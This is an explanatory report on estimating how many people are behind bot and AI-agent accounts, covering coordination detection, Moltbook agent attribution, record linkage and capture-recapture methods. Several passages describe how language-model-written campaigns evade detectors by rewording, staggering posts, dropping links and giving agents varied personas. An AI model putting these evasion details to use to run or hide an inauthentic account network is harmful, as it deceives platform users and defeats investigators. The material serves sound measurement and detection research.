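Even a bot detector that never made a mistake would not show how many people run the bots. If it flagged 100 of a site's 1,000 accounts, one company might run all 100, or 100 hobbyists might run one each. Some of those hobbyists might also own some of the 900 human accounts, and some people might own several of the 900. The detector would give the same output in every case.

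A bot detector would also clear accounts that people run by hand for one person or organization, like the blender company's hundred paid reviewers. Ferrara gives the troll accounts of Russia's Internet Research Agency as a real example. The detector would flag all of Doublespeed's automated TikTok accounts, but it wouldn't show that one company ran them.

Twitter told the Securities and Exchange Commission in a letter that it counted several accounts held by one person as several mDAU, so the total might not reflect the number of people or organisations on the site. The letter also describes a counting error. In 2019 Twitter introduced a feature that let people link their accounts and switch between them, and for three years it counted all of a person's linked accounts as active whenever they used their main account. Twitter corrected the error, which had added less than 1% to mDAU. Even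 after the correction, a person who actively used three accounts in a day would have counted as three, and removing every bot would not have changed that. Duplicate accounts need a separate estimate, which Meta has published for its platforms.

The same detector is even less useful for counting people on a site for agents. On Moltbook, it could at best pick out a few people posing as agents. It would flag every other account, and the result would be the same whether the claimed agents in March had 30,900 owners or 106,916. Detectors will also become less useful for counting people on ordinary social networks as more people let agents post for them, because an automated account will then often be some person's only account. To count people, an investigator needs evidence about which accounts belong to the same person.

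## How can accounts run by the same person be linked?

Two accounts run by the same person usually share something that strangers' accounts would not, such as a payment card or a habit of posting the same links seconds apart. Investigators look for these shared traces and ask how likely unconnected people would be to leave them by chance. Most of the research comes from attempts to catch coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Twitter. Researchers were looking for campaigns, which is easier than working out who runs each account.

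### From shared traces to clusters

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general method that many later studies follow. The investigator picks a trace, connects the accounts that share it, drops the weak connections and sees which groups remain. The team used traces including images, sequences of hashtags and the timing of posts to find groups of Twitter accounts involved in US elections, the Hong Kong protests, the Syrian civil war and cryptocurrency manipulation.

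In the Syrian case, *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) linked accounts that retweeted the same tweet within 10 seconds of its appearance, and looked for groups spreading propaganda against the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organisation. Other researchers link accounts that post identical text, share the same web address or reply to the same tweet.

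Many unrelated people share popular links, so the investigator also has to decide how much weight to give each coincidence as evidence. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) do this in five steps in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*.

1. Count how often each account used each item, where an item is a hashtag, a link or a retweeted post.
2. Multiply each count by ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. Among 1,000 accounts, a hashtag that 500 people used gets a weight of 1.1, while a link that five people used gets 5.3.
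3. Compare the two accounts' weighted lists. The score is 0 if they have no items in common and 1 if they used the same items in the same proportions.
4. Simulate what chance would produce, by dealing out items at random while keeping each account about as active and each item about as popular as it really was. The share of simulated scores at least as high as the real one is the pair's p-value.
5. Combine the p-values from the different kinds of item, and rank accounts by how suspicious their connections are.

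The fourth step matters a lot. In the data on a Cuban operation, Silva and colleagues found two pairs of accounts with nearly the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74. Chance would produce a match at least that close less than 1% of the time for one pair, which used few hashtags, but more than 90% of the time for the other, which used many. Two unconnected accounts with 500 hashtag uses each would typically score above 0.9.

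### How well the method works

Silva and colleagues tested their method on nine operations that a platform had already identified, mixed with ordinary accounts that had discussed the same topics. Given one account of each kind, the best version rated the operation's account as more suspicious about 75% of the time on average. The results ranged from almost 100% for a Venezuelan operation to 34% for an Iranian one, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The method also needs active accounts, and the team excluded about half of the roughly 9,800 accounts in the operations because they had left too few traces.

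A cluster of accounts is poor evidence on its own. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) searched for unusually dense groups in 26 known operations, taking one type of action at a time. When the baseline allowed for each account's daily routine, their theory predicted that detection was impossible in 51 cases. They still found a significantly dense group in 47 of those cases, but the typical group contained none of the operation's accounts.

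The choice of baseline also affects how easy detection looks. If an investigator treats almost any similarity in timing as suspicious, 84% of the cases in this study count as easy to detect, but ordinary users also look coordinated. If the investigator instead assumes that people react to a viral post at about the same time, only 36% of the cases count as easy, and the investigator mistakes some real coordination for ordinary behavior.

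The theory also shows why small holdings are so hard to find. Iannucci and colleagues give each pair of accounts a score of −ln(p) − 1, which averages zero for unconnected pairs. If a group of k accounts is hidden among n, and k is fairly small, a standard fast test detects the group when its average score exceeds roughly

√n / (k − 1)

On a site with 10,000 accounts, a group of 100 needs an average score of about 1 to be found, meaning that a typical pair's coincidences would happen by chance about one time in seven. A group of ten needs an average score of 11, which lowers that chance to about one in 180,000. Slower methods could in theory find groups with lower scores, but there are about 10³³ possible groups of ten to check.

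Someone with just two accounts is even harder to catch. The site has about 50 million pairs of accounts, so even if the investigator only accepts a match that two strangers would produce one time in a million, they will wrongly link about 50 pairs of strangers. These methods are therefore much better at finding large fleets than at finding the many people who may have a second or third account.

The platforms' labels record which accounts belonged to an operation, but not which employee or contractor ran each one. Even a perfect score on these tests therefore doesn't show that a method can tell one person's accounts from a colleague's, which it would need to do to count people.

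### Campaigns that a language model writes

Operators of older campaigns were often careless and posted the same text from many accounts at the same moment. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested campaigns written by a language model. They took real messages from 195 channels on Telegram, an app where channels broadcast to subscribers, and added up to 20 fake channels to the data. Each fake channel copied the voice of a real one, published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, and pushed an invented story up to four times a day.

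The percentages below show how often each detector rated a fake channel as more suspicious than a real one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Trace | Campaign leaves the trace | Campaign avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 100% | 36–53%, when each channel rewords the story |
| Posting at the same time | 95–97% | 42–54%, when posts are spread over six hours |
| Same web link | 100% | About 50%, when posts have no link |
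| Similar meaning | 100% | 87–94%, when each channel posts a vague story once a day |

An operator can easily reword posts, stagger them and leave out links. Similarity of meaning is harder to avoid because the channels have to push the same story, and the detector found it even when half of the channels were in Russian and half in English.

Even at 94%, the top of the 87–94% range in the last row, the average fake channel has about 12 of the 195 real channels ranked above it, enough to fill an analyst's list of the ten most suspicious. Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that such a list contained one fake channel on average when the model reworded the story, and usually none when each channel told it in its own voice.

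### Traces that only platforms hold

Platforms have better evidence than outside researchers because they can log the internet address behind each login, details of the device and browser, recovery emails, phone numbers and payment cards. Strangers rarely share a phone or a bank card, and someone who rewords all of a campaign's posts may still pay for everything from one payment account.

Some of these traces are weak evidence that the same person runs two accounts. A university, a mobile network or a VPN can put thousands of people behind one internet address. AI agents are even harder to link because many run on servers rented from the same few cloud companies and connect without a browser, which leaves fewer device details to compare. Determined operators can also buy separate devices, as Doublespeed did for its phone farm.

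Combining traces can provide stronger evidence that two accounts share an owner. Suppose a random pair of accounts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing an owner, and a matching internet address is 1,000 times more common among pairs that do than among pairs that don't. An address match raises the chance to only about 9%. If the pair also matches on a second trace, and that match is 100 times more common among pairs that share an owner, the chance rises to about 91%.

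This calculation assumes that the traces are independent, but often they aren't. Two colleagues in one office may share an internet address, a make of laptop and a company card because they have the same employer. Silva and colleagues multiply p-values across traces in a similar way, and warn that the result is not a true probability because the traces are related.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that anyone dealing with an agent, including a platform, can observe its behaviour but not its calls to the underlying model. The company that supplies the model sees the calls and the paying account but not what the agent does elsewhere. Neither side can link the agent to the account using only its own records.

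### Four busy commenters on Moltbook

The four Moltbook accounts that Li attributes to one person (EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone) are a good test of how well public traces can link accounts. They wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of those Li had collected up to 5 February. Their share of all comments on the site may have been smaller. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counted 814,983 comments on 5 February alone, twice as many as Li had for the whole period.

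Timing is the main evidence for a single controller. At least two of the four accounts commented on each of 877 posts, with a median gap of 12 seconds between their comments, and about three quarters of the gaps were under a minute. The accounts also made 99.8% of their dated comments on 5 February and almost always chose posts with fewer than ten upvotes.

These coincidences need a baseline too. EnronEnjoyer posted 46,074 comments, nearly all on one day, or about one every two seconds. Two strangers running scripts that fast, both replying to the newest posts, would sometimes have commented on the same post close together. Li mentions comparing the gaps with what independent accounts would produce but gives no figures. The shared date is also less striking than it seems, because 5 February was the busiest day for comments on the whole site in Dube and colleagues' data. Still, the four accounts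 took about 12 minutes on average to reply to a new post. Unrelated scripts should often have replied minutes apart, so the 12-second gap favours one controller.

The text of the comments, however, seems to be evidence against a single operator. Li measured how similar each account's comments were to one another, on a scale where 1 means the same content. The four accounts averaged 0.157, compared with 0.258 for 200 randomly chosen commenters, so their comments were more varied than usual. Li concedes that this is "counter to the single-operator hypothesis" and suggests that either several operators ran the accounts or one operator varied the prompts on purpose.

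But variety is weak evidence of several operators, because a language model that replies to thousands of posts on different subjects will write thousands of different comments, whoever runs it. The similarity between comments from different accounts in the group is more useful. It was 0.160, almost the same as the similarity within each account. If four people had each written their own instructions, each account's comments should have resembled one another more than they resembled the other accounts' comments. All four accounts seem to have drawn on the same pool of comments, which fits a single controller. The result would mean little, though, if any two Moltbook accounts scored about 0.16, and Li doesn't report how similar unrelated accounts are.

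One person probably ran all four accounts, but this conclusion depends on the short gaps, which a slightly more careful operator could have removed by adding a random delay.

### Why regular timing does not show who is in control

Li also used timing to judge whether an agent was acting on its own or because a person had prompted it. Agents built on OpenClaw have a "heartbeat", a timer that makes them check Moltbook, usually every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent would post at regular intervals if only the timer triggered it, and at irregular intervals if a person prompted it.

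Li measured how regularly each agent posted using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. One that posts four times at half-hour intervals and then again 14.5 hours later has the same average gap but scores about 1.5. Li called agents below 0.5 autonomous and those above 1.0 human-influenced. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents had posted often enough to classify. Of these, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure and 54.8% were human-influenced.

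The coefficient measures scheduling. If someone puts a hundred spam agents on a timer, every one will look autonomous even though that person controls them all. An agent left to itself can also look irregular. If it wakes every four hours and posts with probability q each time, its coefficient is √(1 − q). An agent that posts at half of its wake-ups scores 0.71, which is outside Li's autonomous range. To score below 0.5, it has to post at more than three quarters of them.

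The agents that Li classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but a four-hour heartbeat wakes an agent only six times. Many of them were probably following another timer, such as a script their owner wrote.

Li's main check on the measure used a shutdown of Moltbook, which went offline for about 44 hours after the security breach. When it returned on 3 February, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and concludes that human-run agents returned first. But Li also writes that heartbeat agents "resumed posting before human operators re-engaged", because 47.9% of the agents active from 3 to 6 February had regular timing. Both statements appear in the newest version, dated 12 February.

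The two percentages cover different periods and could both be correct, but the explanations conflict. If every agent needed a person to reconnect it, the heartbeat agents could not have come back before their owners did.

The 36.9% is also out of date. It matches the share of irregular agents in Li's 7 February version, but the share is 54.8% in the newer version. In the earlier version, irregular timing also correlated with promotional posts and with owners with no followers. Neither correlation was statistically significant after Li changed the method and added more data.

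The shutdown may have created the result. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, with 20 normal gaps and one 44-hour gap from the shutdown, has a coefficient of about 1.4, so Li would class it as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps shorter than a second but doesn't mention removing the shutdown gap. Unless the paper leaves out a step, agents that posted both before and after the shutdown would usually look irregular because of that gap. A three-day window that starts after the restart doesn't contain it, which could explain why so many more agents looked regular in that window.

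Li notes that the study took under three weeks from data collection to manuscript and may still contain errors. Even a perfect version of this measure would not link accounts, because two agents that both post every four hours may have the same default settings.

The restart could also have helped link accounts, because someone with fifty agents would probably have reconnected them in one sitting. Groups of agents that reappeared within minutes of one another would have been worth checking for a common owner.

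### Linking accounts by how they write

Authorship analysis is much older than social media. Classical methods compare habits that writers barely notice, such as how often they use words like "of" and "but", how they build sentences and which short strings of letters recur. These methods usually require training a program on samples of the authors' writing.

Language models have made it easier to link accounts by writing style. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) presents a system that measures stylistic features of two texts, describes the measurements in writing, and has a language model judge whether the same person wrote both. The system needs no extra training for each new set of authors.

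A model can also compare what people say about themselves. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a process that summarises accounts, searches for likely matches and ranks the candidates. Using only publicly available models, this process outperformed classical methods at linking pseudonymous accounts to real identities or to each other. Every small detail a person gives away, such as a home town or an unusual hobby, raises the chance of a match.

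Investigators could link agents by comparing what their posts say about their owners. Before the shutdown, 17.2% of Moltbook posts used phrases such as "my human", according to Li. If two agents both describe an owner who is a left-handed vet in Leeds, they probably have the same one. The method is much less useful for agents that post mostly about cryptocurrency, and an owner can tell an agent to invent a life story. Investigators may also find out who the owners are when they only need to count them.

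### Strangers with one model, and one person with many voices

In classical authorship analysis, a consistent style points to a person, but with AI agents it may only point to the model. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) notes that models pick up stylistic habits in training that may persist however people prompt them. These habits can distinguish even closely related models. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that one classifier can tell programs by GPT-4.1 from programs by GPT-4o with more than 97% accuracy.

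Matching agents by style is useful for identifying their models but not their owners. If a third of a site's 10,000 agents use one model, even a perfect classifier would leave about 5.5 million pairs of agents with matching styles, and in nearly all of those pairs the two agents could belong to people who don't know each other.

Shared software makes strangers' agents even more alike. Dube and colleagues examined OpenClaw and concluded that an agent's posts depend mainly on the text the model is given when it writes, including the agent's identity file, its instructions and the thread it is reading. If two people install the same program and change few settings, their agents will read the same threads with similar instructions. The agents' replies may then match closely even if the owners don't know each other.

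This undermines the assumption that legitimate users are somewhat unique. Detectors of inauthentic behaviour depend on that assumption, as *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains. In a second experiment, Antonakaki and Ioannidis replaced most of the real Telegram channels with simulated ones, all written by the same model as the campaign. By the detector's measure, the ordinary channels were then about 40 times more alike than the real ones had been.

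Comparing meaning had found the reworded campaign perfectly among real channels, but in the simulation it rated a campaign channel above an ordinary one only about 60% of the time. To catch 80% of the campaign, it had to flag more than half of the 120 ordinary channels. The simulation is an extreme case, because every channel used the same model and reacted to the same news sources, and the campaign channels published more cover posts than before. A site whose agents use several models should be less uniform, but nobody has measured by how much.

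One person can also make their agents look as if they belong to many different people. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) describes how an agent's owner on Moltbook sets its personality by writing a file called SOUL.md. One owner can give fifty agents different personalities by writing fifty of these files, or by having a language model write them.

Agents' disguises are imperfect, but the flaws don't help much with linking accounts. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research showing that agents drift from their assigned roles towards the behaviour they learned in training. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) finds that language models still have trouble imitating the writing styles of everyday authors. When one person's agents drift back towards their model's usual style, they resemble other people's agents on that model as much as they resemble each other.

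Language models therefore make both false merges and false splits more likely. Traces that don't come from the model are more reliable. Agents that all promote the same obscure cryptocurrency wallet are suspicious whatever their style, because default settings can't explain the match. Sudden bursts of posts can also suggest a shared operator. 10a Labs found two spam campaigns on Moltbook that peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute, which thousands of separate owners would be very unlikely to produce by accident.

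### Common control or common cause?

Common control is only one possible explanation for a link between two accounts. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that viral trends and shared identities can align people's behaviour without any plan. It also cites evidence that AI agents can reproduce the patterns of a coordinated campaign when no person is directing them. *Detecting Coordinated Behaviour on Video-First Platforms* (2025) acknowledges that its method for finding coordination on TikTok probably picks up many users who just happened to act alike.

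Planned coordination doesn't show how many principals there are either. The blender company's hundred paid reviewers serve one principal, but if a hundred happy customers agree in a chat group to post the same praise, there are a hundred principals. The posts and their timing could be identical in both cases. An investigator would need other evidence, such as who paid for the accounts or who could order the posting to stop.

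Mistaking agreement for control can also hurt some groups more than others. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis set their detector to catch 80% of a quiet campaign among real channels, it wrongly flagged 27% of the channels aligned with Iran, but 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small, so the rates are uncertain. Channels were most at risk of being wrongly flagged if they repeated the same news agencies or echoed one another, as people who share a cause often do.

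Linking accounts becomes harder when a campaign succeeds in persuading people. In the simulation, 15 ordinary channels with no other connection to the campaign read the planted story and retold it in their own words. The detector wrongly flagged about 65 ordinary channels, including 11 of these 15. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest looking at an account's history and at who influenced whom, since a channel with years of unrelated posts before it took up the story is more likely to have been persuaded by the campaign than to be part of it.

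## How do linked accounts become an estimate of the number of people?

Once investigators know which pairs of accounts probably share an owner, they can sort the accounts into groups and count the groups. The simplest rule puts two accounts in the same group if any chain of links connects them. If A matches B and B matches C, all three count as one owner's accounts, even if A and C have nothing in common. An account with no links forms a group of its own.

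### How small errors ruin a count

Suppose a site has 10,000 accounts, each with a different owner. The accounts form about 50 million pairs. If the investigator wrongly links one pair in 10,000, there are about 5,000 false links, and counting each group of linked accounts as one owner gives about 5,000 owners. If the error rate doubles, the investigator still judges 99.98% of the pairs correctly, but the count falls to about 1,600, and some 80% of the accounts end up in one group that seems to belong to a single person. The effective number of principals, which should be 10,000, is then about 1.6.

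The count collapses because false links form chains. The important quantity is c, the average number of false links per account, which is roughly the number of accounts times the error rate. The mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi worked out around 1960 what happens when links fall at random. While c is below 1, the groups stay small and nearly every false link lowers the count by one. Above 1, a giant group forms. An account stays out of the giant group only if none of its links leads into it, so the share S of accounts inside the group solves

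S = 1 − e^(−cS)

When c is 2, S is about 0.80.

Since c grows with the size of the site, an error rate that barely affects the count on a small site can ruin it on a large one. With one false link per 10,000 pairs, an investigator would count about 950 owners on a site with 1,000 of them, but only about six on a site with 100,000.

In practice, false links are rarely spread at random. If 100 strangers use the same university network and the investigator links them all to one another, this creates 4,950 false links, but the count drops only from 10,000 to 9,901. Roughly the same number of false links can therefore lower the count by 1% or 50%, depending on which accounts they connect.

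Missed links raise the count. If a method finds only half of the true links, half of the people with two accounts will be counted twice. Someone with fifty accounts will almost certainly be counted once, because their accounts form 1,225 pairs and half of those links are more than enough to connect all fifty.

### Stricter groups and known cases

An investigator can prevent these chains by letting an account join a group only if it matches every member. Three accounts with different owners then end up in one group only if all three pairs match by mistake. The table shows the result of each rule for the site with 10,000 owners, assuming false links occur at random.

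| Pairs wrongly linked | False links | Owners counted if a chain is enough | Owners counted if every pair must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50 | 9,950 | 9,950 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 500 | 9,500 | 9,550 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 7,500 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 10,000 | 1,600 | 6,700 |

But the strict rule breaks up real fleets. If the method finds 80% of true links, it will almost never find all 1,225 links between one person's fifty accounts, so that person will count as several owners. One compromise requires an account to match more than half of the group. Each of the fifty accounts matches about 39 of the other 49, so most of the fleet stays together, while a stranger's account with one chance link to a pair or a larger group stays out.

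To choose a rule, the investigator needs to know how often the method makes each kind of error, which requires accounts whose owners are known. A platform could use test accounts it created itself, or ask some owners to list all their agents. It would need many such accounts, because if a method makes no mistakes in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n. To show that the method wrongly links fewer than one pair in 10,000, the platform would need about 30,000 pairs of accounts with different owners, which 250 unrelated people could supply. To show a rate below one in a million, it would need about 2,450 people. Both figures are too low because pairs that share an account aren't independent. People who volunteer a list of their agents also aren't trying to hide them, so the platform would still know little about the method's error rates for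 people who are.

Statisticians in record linkage, the field of matching records of the same person across databases, have looked for other ways to measure errors. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) covers the case where one of the two lists is a complete census without duplicates. A record that matches nobody in the census must have a missed link, and a record that matches three people must have at least two false links. To use this method, a site would need a complete list of its agents' owners, and it would then have little need for an estimate.

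Record linkage researchers usually report what share of a method's links are correct and what share of the true links it finds. *Multifile Partitioning for Record Linkage and Duplicate Detection* (2021) also checks how close each method's count comes to the true number of people or things in the data, which was 500 in its simulations. This check is worthwhile because methods with equally many false links can give very different counts, as the university example shows. *False Discovery estimation in Record Linkage* (2025) notes that the common starting assumption that every pattern of links is equally likely tends to make the estimated number of individuals too high.

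Investigators should also publish a range instead of a single figure, but comparing the results of several grouping rules isn't enough to produce a good one. In the table's third row, the two rules give 5,000 and 7,500, but the true number is 10,000, because false links lower both counts. A better range would cover the numbers of owners that could have produced the observed count, given the measured error rates. Like the correction for a bot detector's mistakes, this method is imprecise when the error rate is known only roughly. If the rate rises from one error in 20,000 pairs to one in 5,000, the chain rule's count for the same 10,000 people falls from 7,500 to 1,600.

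### Estimating from two samples

Often nobody can examine every account. Capture–recapture methods estimate the size of a population from incomplete samples that overlap. Their uses range from counting animals to estimating how many people a census missed (Račinskij, 2020, *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation*).

Suppose an investigator identifies the operators of the agents that post during one hour on Monday and finds 200 operators. The investigator does the same on Thursday and finds 150, of whom 30 were also in Monday's sample. So Monday's sample contained a fifth of the operators found on Thursday. If it also contained a fifth of all operators, there are 1,000 in total. In general, with n₁ operators in one sample, n₂ in the other and m in both,

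estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m = 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

Because the overlap is only 30, chance alone gives this estimate a 95% range of roughly 700 to 1,300. The method also depends on several assumptions, and the error can be larger if any of them is false.

- The population must not change between the samples. Suppose there really are 1,000 operators and the platform bans 100 of the 200 it found on Monday. A sample of 150 on Thursday would then include only about 17 of Monday's operators, and the estimate would rise to about 1,800 when only 900 are left.
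- The investigator must recognise an operator who appears twice. Missing ten of the 30 matches raises the estimate to 1,500, and adding ten false matches lowers it to 750.
- Operators must be equally likely to turn up, at least in one of the samples, and turning up once must not change the chance of turning up again.

Equal chances are unrealistic for AI agents because someone with a thousand agents is much more likely to appear in any sample than someone with one. If 100 large operators each have a 90% chance of appearing in a sample, and 900 small ones each have a 10% chance, each sample will contain about 90 large and 90 small operators. About 81 large ones and 9 small ones will be in both samples, so the estimate is 180 × 180 / 90 = 360, although there are 1,000 operators. The large operators keep reappearing, which makes it look as if the investigator has found most of the population.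 Estimating the two groups separately fixes this, since 90 × 90 / 81 gives 100 and 90 × 90 / 9 gives 900. But the investigator has to know who the large operators are, and a large operator who hides will look like many small ones.

If the samples are small, the formula estimates the effective number of principals. The probability that two randomly chosen agents have the same principal is the sum of the principals' squared shares of the agents, so the expected number of matches is about n₁ × n₂ times that sum. Dividing n₁ × n₂ by the number of matches therefore estimates the effective number. Small samples of the Second Life accounts described earlier would give an estimate of about 121 people, when there were 378. An investigator could use the formula to measure how concentrated control is, but shouldn't present the result as a headcount.

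Statisticians have paid a lot of attention to errors in recognising operators. *Linkage Free Dual System Estimation* (2019) explains that the links between the two lists must usually be perfect for the estimate to be unbiased, and that existing corrections need an estimate of the linking errors. It proposes a method that avoids linking the lists but still relies on the assumptions of a standard model of how records match. Račinskij keeps the links and proposes a simple correction that also makes it easy to calculate a margin of error.

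### Estimating from one sample

In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao published a formula that needs only one sample. Suppose an audit traces 1,000 randomly chosen agents to 300 owners. Of these, 200 turn up once and 50 turn up twice, so the other 50 own the remaining 700 agents. If f₁ is the number of owners seen once and f₂ the number seen twice, then

total ≥ owners seen + f₁² / (2 × f₂) = 300 + 200² / (2 × 50) = 700

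If many owners turn up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. Suppose there are N owners, each of whom turns up λ times on average, and that the number of appearances follows the Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare independent events. The expected number of owners who never turn up is then Ne^(−λ), the number seen once is Nλe^(−λ), and the number seen twice is Nλ²e^(−λ)/2. Squaring the second expression and dividing by twice the third gives the first. If some owners are more likely to turn up than others, the number of unseen owners is at least this large, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so the formula gives a lower bound rather than a best guess. There could be 700 owners in the example, or 5,000 if most own a single agent that the audit was unlikely to pick.

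Known large operators do little to distort the count, because the estimate of unseen owners depends only on how many owners appear once or twice in the sample. If the largest 50 owners have 700 of the sampled agents, the estimate is the same whether most of those agents belong to one giant fleet or several medium ones.

But Chao's formula is very sensitive to mistakes about owners seen only once or twice. If the investigator wrongly splits ten of the owners seen twice, the bound rises from 700 to 915. If the investigator instead wrongly merges twenty of the owners seen once into ten pairs, it falls to 560. Failing to link a large fleet can cause an even bigger error. Suppose 100 of the 200 "owners" seen once are actually one person. Correct links would lower the bound to 301, so the published figure of "at least 700" could be more than twice the true number.

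The estimate also requires that single appearances result from chance, not from a rule. Of the 106,916 X handles in the Passau team's Moltbook data, only eight had more than one agent. If each of the eight had two, Chao's formula would imply that over 700 million people owned Moltbook agents. This figure is absurdly high because the site's limit of one agent per X account produced the single appearances.

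Even so, an estimate of the total can be accurate even when many records are grouped incorrectly. *Theoretical Limits of Record Linkage and Microclustering* (2017) describes a simulation in which only a small proportion of records were grouped correctly, but the estimated population was still accurate. The work came from human rights research, where several incomplete databases may record the same people. The estimate used only the number of people who appeared in each combination of databases, and those totals can stay accurate despite many individual mistakes if the mistakes offset one another. People who hide their fleets cause only false splits, so their errors won't cancel out.

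### Machines behind one internet address

Network researchers faced the same problem more than twenty years ago. Many home routers make several computers appear to share one internet address, so counting addresses understates the number of machines.

*A Technique for Counting NATted Hosts* (Bellovin, 2002) showed how to tell apart computers behind the same router using the identification number on each packet of data they send. On many operating systems, this number came from a counter that went up by one with each packet. Two computers would usually be at different points in their counting, so their packets formed two rising sequences. Bellovin's program sorted packets into sequences, joined fragments that nearly met, discarded any sequence with fewer than 50 packets and counted the rest.

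Bellovin tested the program on traffic from machines with separate addresses on a research facility's wireless network, because with real shared addresses he couldn't have checked the answers. He divided the traffic into blocks of 16 addresses and ran the program without showing it the addresses. The count was never off by more than one, and Bellovin attributes the miscounts to machines that had sent very few packets. The program also made the same two errors that occur in counting principals. When two counters reached similar values, it sometimes assigned one machine's packets to another, and in one case it counted two machines as three.

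The method worked well because nobody was trying to hide the machines. It couldn't handle operating systems that chose the identification numbers at random, and a router could have defeated it by rewriting the numbers, although none of the commercial devices Bellovin tested did so. *NAT usage in Residential Broadband Networks*, by Maier, Schneider and Feldmann, later added another clue, the descriptions that browsers send of themselves when they load a page. An estimate of the number of people behind AI agents could be tested as Bellovin tested his, by withholding the identities of known owners from the method and comparing its count with the true number. But the test would also need to include known owners who had tried to make their agents look as if they belonged to different people.

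### The dispute over botnet sizes

A botnet is a network of infected computers that someone controls remotely. Security researchers have published very different sizes for the same botnets, partly because they were counting different things. Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues (2007) argue in *My Botnet is Bigger than Yours (Maybe, Better than Yours)* that "botnet size" has no clear definition. In their results section, *Large Botnets May Not Be So Big After All*, counting the ID that each infected machine announced gave sizes of over 450,000, while counting internet addresses gave sizes of around 100,000. Normally only a few thousand machines were online at once. For the same reason, Moltbook has more registered agents than agents that post.

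Counting addresses can also make a botnet look too large, because internet providers regularly give their customers new addresses. Böck, Levin and colleagues, in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*, cite a finding that daily address counts overstated the size of the Torpig botnet by 36.5%. Researchers often avoid double counting by counting addresses over an hour or less, but then they miss machines in countries where it is night.

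Böck and colleagues instead measure how often each network changes its customers' addresses and correct for it. If an address lasts d days and researchers watch for T days, each machine will use about 1 + T/d addresses, with the extra one counted because researchers usually start watching partway through an address's life. If addresses change daily and researchers watch for a week, each machine uses about eight, so 80,000 addresses mean about 10,000 machines. They correct each network separately and give a confidence interval for the total. Over 28 days, their method was 51.6% more accurate than the best existing one for one botnet and 69.1% more accurate for another.

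A platform could try something similar by dividing its total number of accounts by the number a typical owner has. But owners decide for themselves how many accounts to open, whereas an internet provider changes addresses on a fairly regular schedule for all its customers. An average taken from hobbyists with two agents each would be useless for a spammer with 10,000.

Some of the people who publish counts also benefit from large ones. eWeek's *Botnet Sizes Exaggerated to Gain More Funding for Defenses* reports that ENISA, the EU's network security agency, concluded that botnet figures were inaccurate because there was a lot of incentive to exaggerate. But honest counts can differ just as widely. Network Computing's *Flashback Shows Need For Better Botnet Measurements* reports that counts of infected Macs in the Flashback botnet on a single day ranged from just over half a million to a million.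 One security firm later said infections had dropped to tens of thousands, while another still found 700,000.

### How Meta counts people

Meta publishes the largest regular estimate of the number of people behind a set of accounts. Its *Earnings Presentation Q2 2026* (2026) defines "daily active people" as registered, logged-in users who visit Facebook, Instagram, Messenger or WhatsApp through an app or browser on a given day. The average for September 2026 was 3.64 billion, up from 3.54 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

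Meta doesn't require people to connect their accounts, so it has to work out which accounts belong to the same person. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing for investors, describes machine learning models that match accounts by device, internet address and user name. For WhatsApp, where encryption hides most activity, Meta relies mainly on phone numbers and device details. It then calibrates the models against surveys of users. Meta puts the error margin at about 3% but warns that the actual error could be larger. It also says its estimates have sometimes exceeded other organisations' estimates of the total number of people online.

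At September's level, 3% is about 109 million people, slightly more than the growth Meta reported for the whole year. The growth may still be real, because an error that stays the same from year to year cancels out when we subtract one figure from the other. But Meta sometimes changes its models and surveys, and it acknowledges that the figures may show trends that didn't happen.

The daily total also includes some "people" who consist entirely of accounts that break the rules, such as bots and spam. Meta estimated in its *Annual Report 2024* that these made up less than 3% of daily active people. A year later the figure was less than 5%, which would be up to 182 million at September's level. Meta attributes the increase to a change in method, including new signals and more weight on recent activity, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the real share changed, if at all. The percentage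 excludes anyone with both a spam account and an ordinary active account, so it doesn't measure how many people run bots.

Meta used to publish a separate estimate of duplicate accounts, which users keep in addition to a main one. In its *Form 10-Q* (2023), Meta estimated that duplicates made up about 11% of Facebook's monthly users in late 2022, with a higher share in countries such as the Philippines and Vietnam. Another 4–5% were false accounts, which included both spam and harmless profiles for pets or businesses. If no account fell into both categories, every 100 monthly users represented about 84 or 85 people. Meta moved from counting Facebook users to counting people across its apps, and the measurement section of its 2024 annual report no longer gives a figure for duplicates. The newer count is closer to what most readers want to know, but they can no longer see how many accounts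 Meta merged to reach it.

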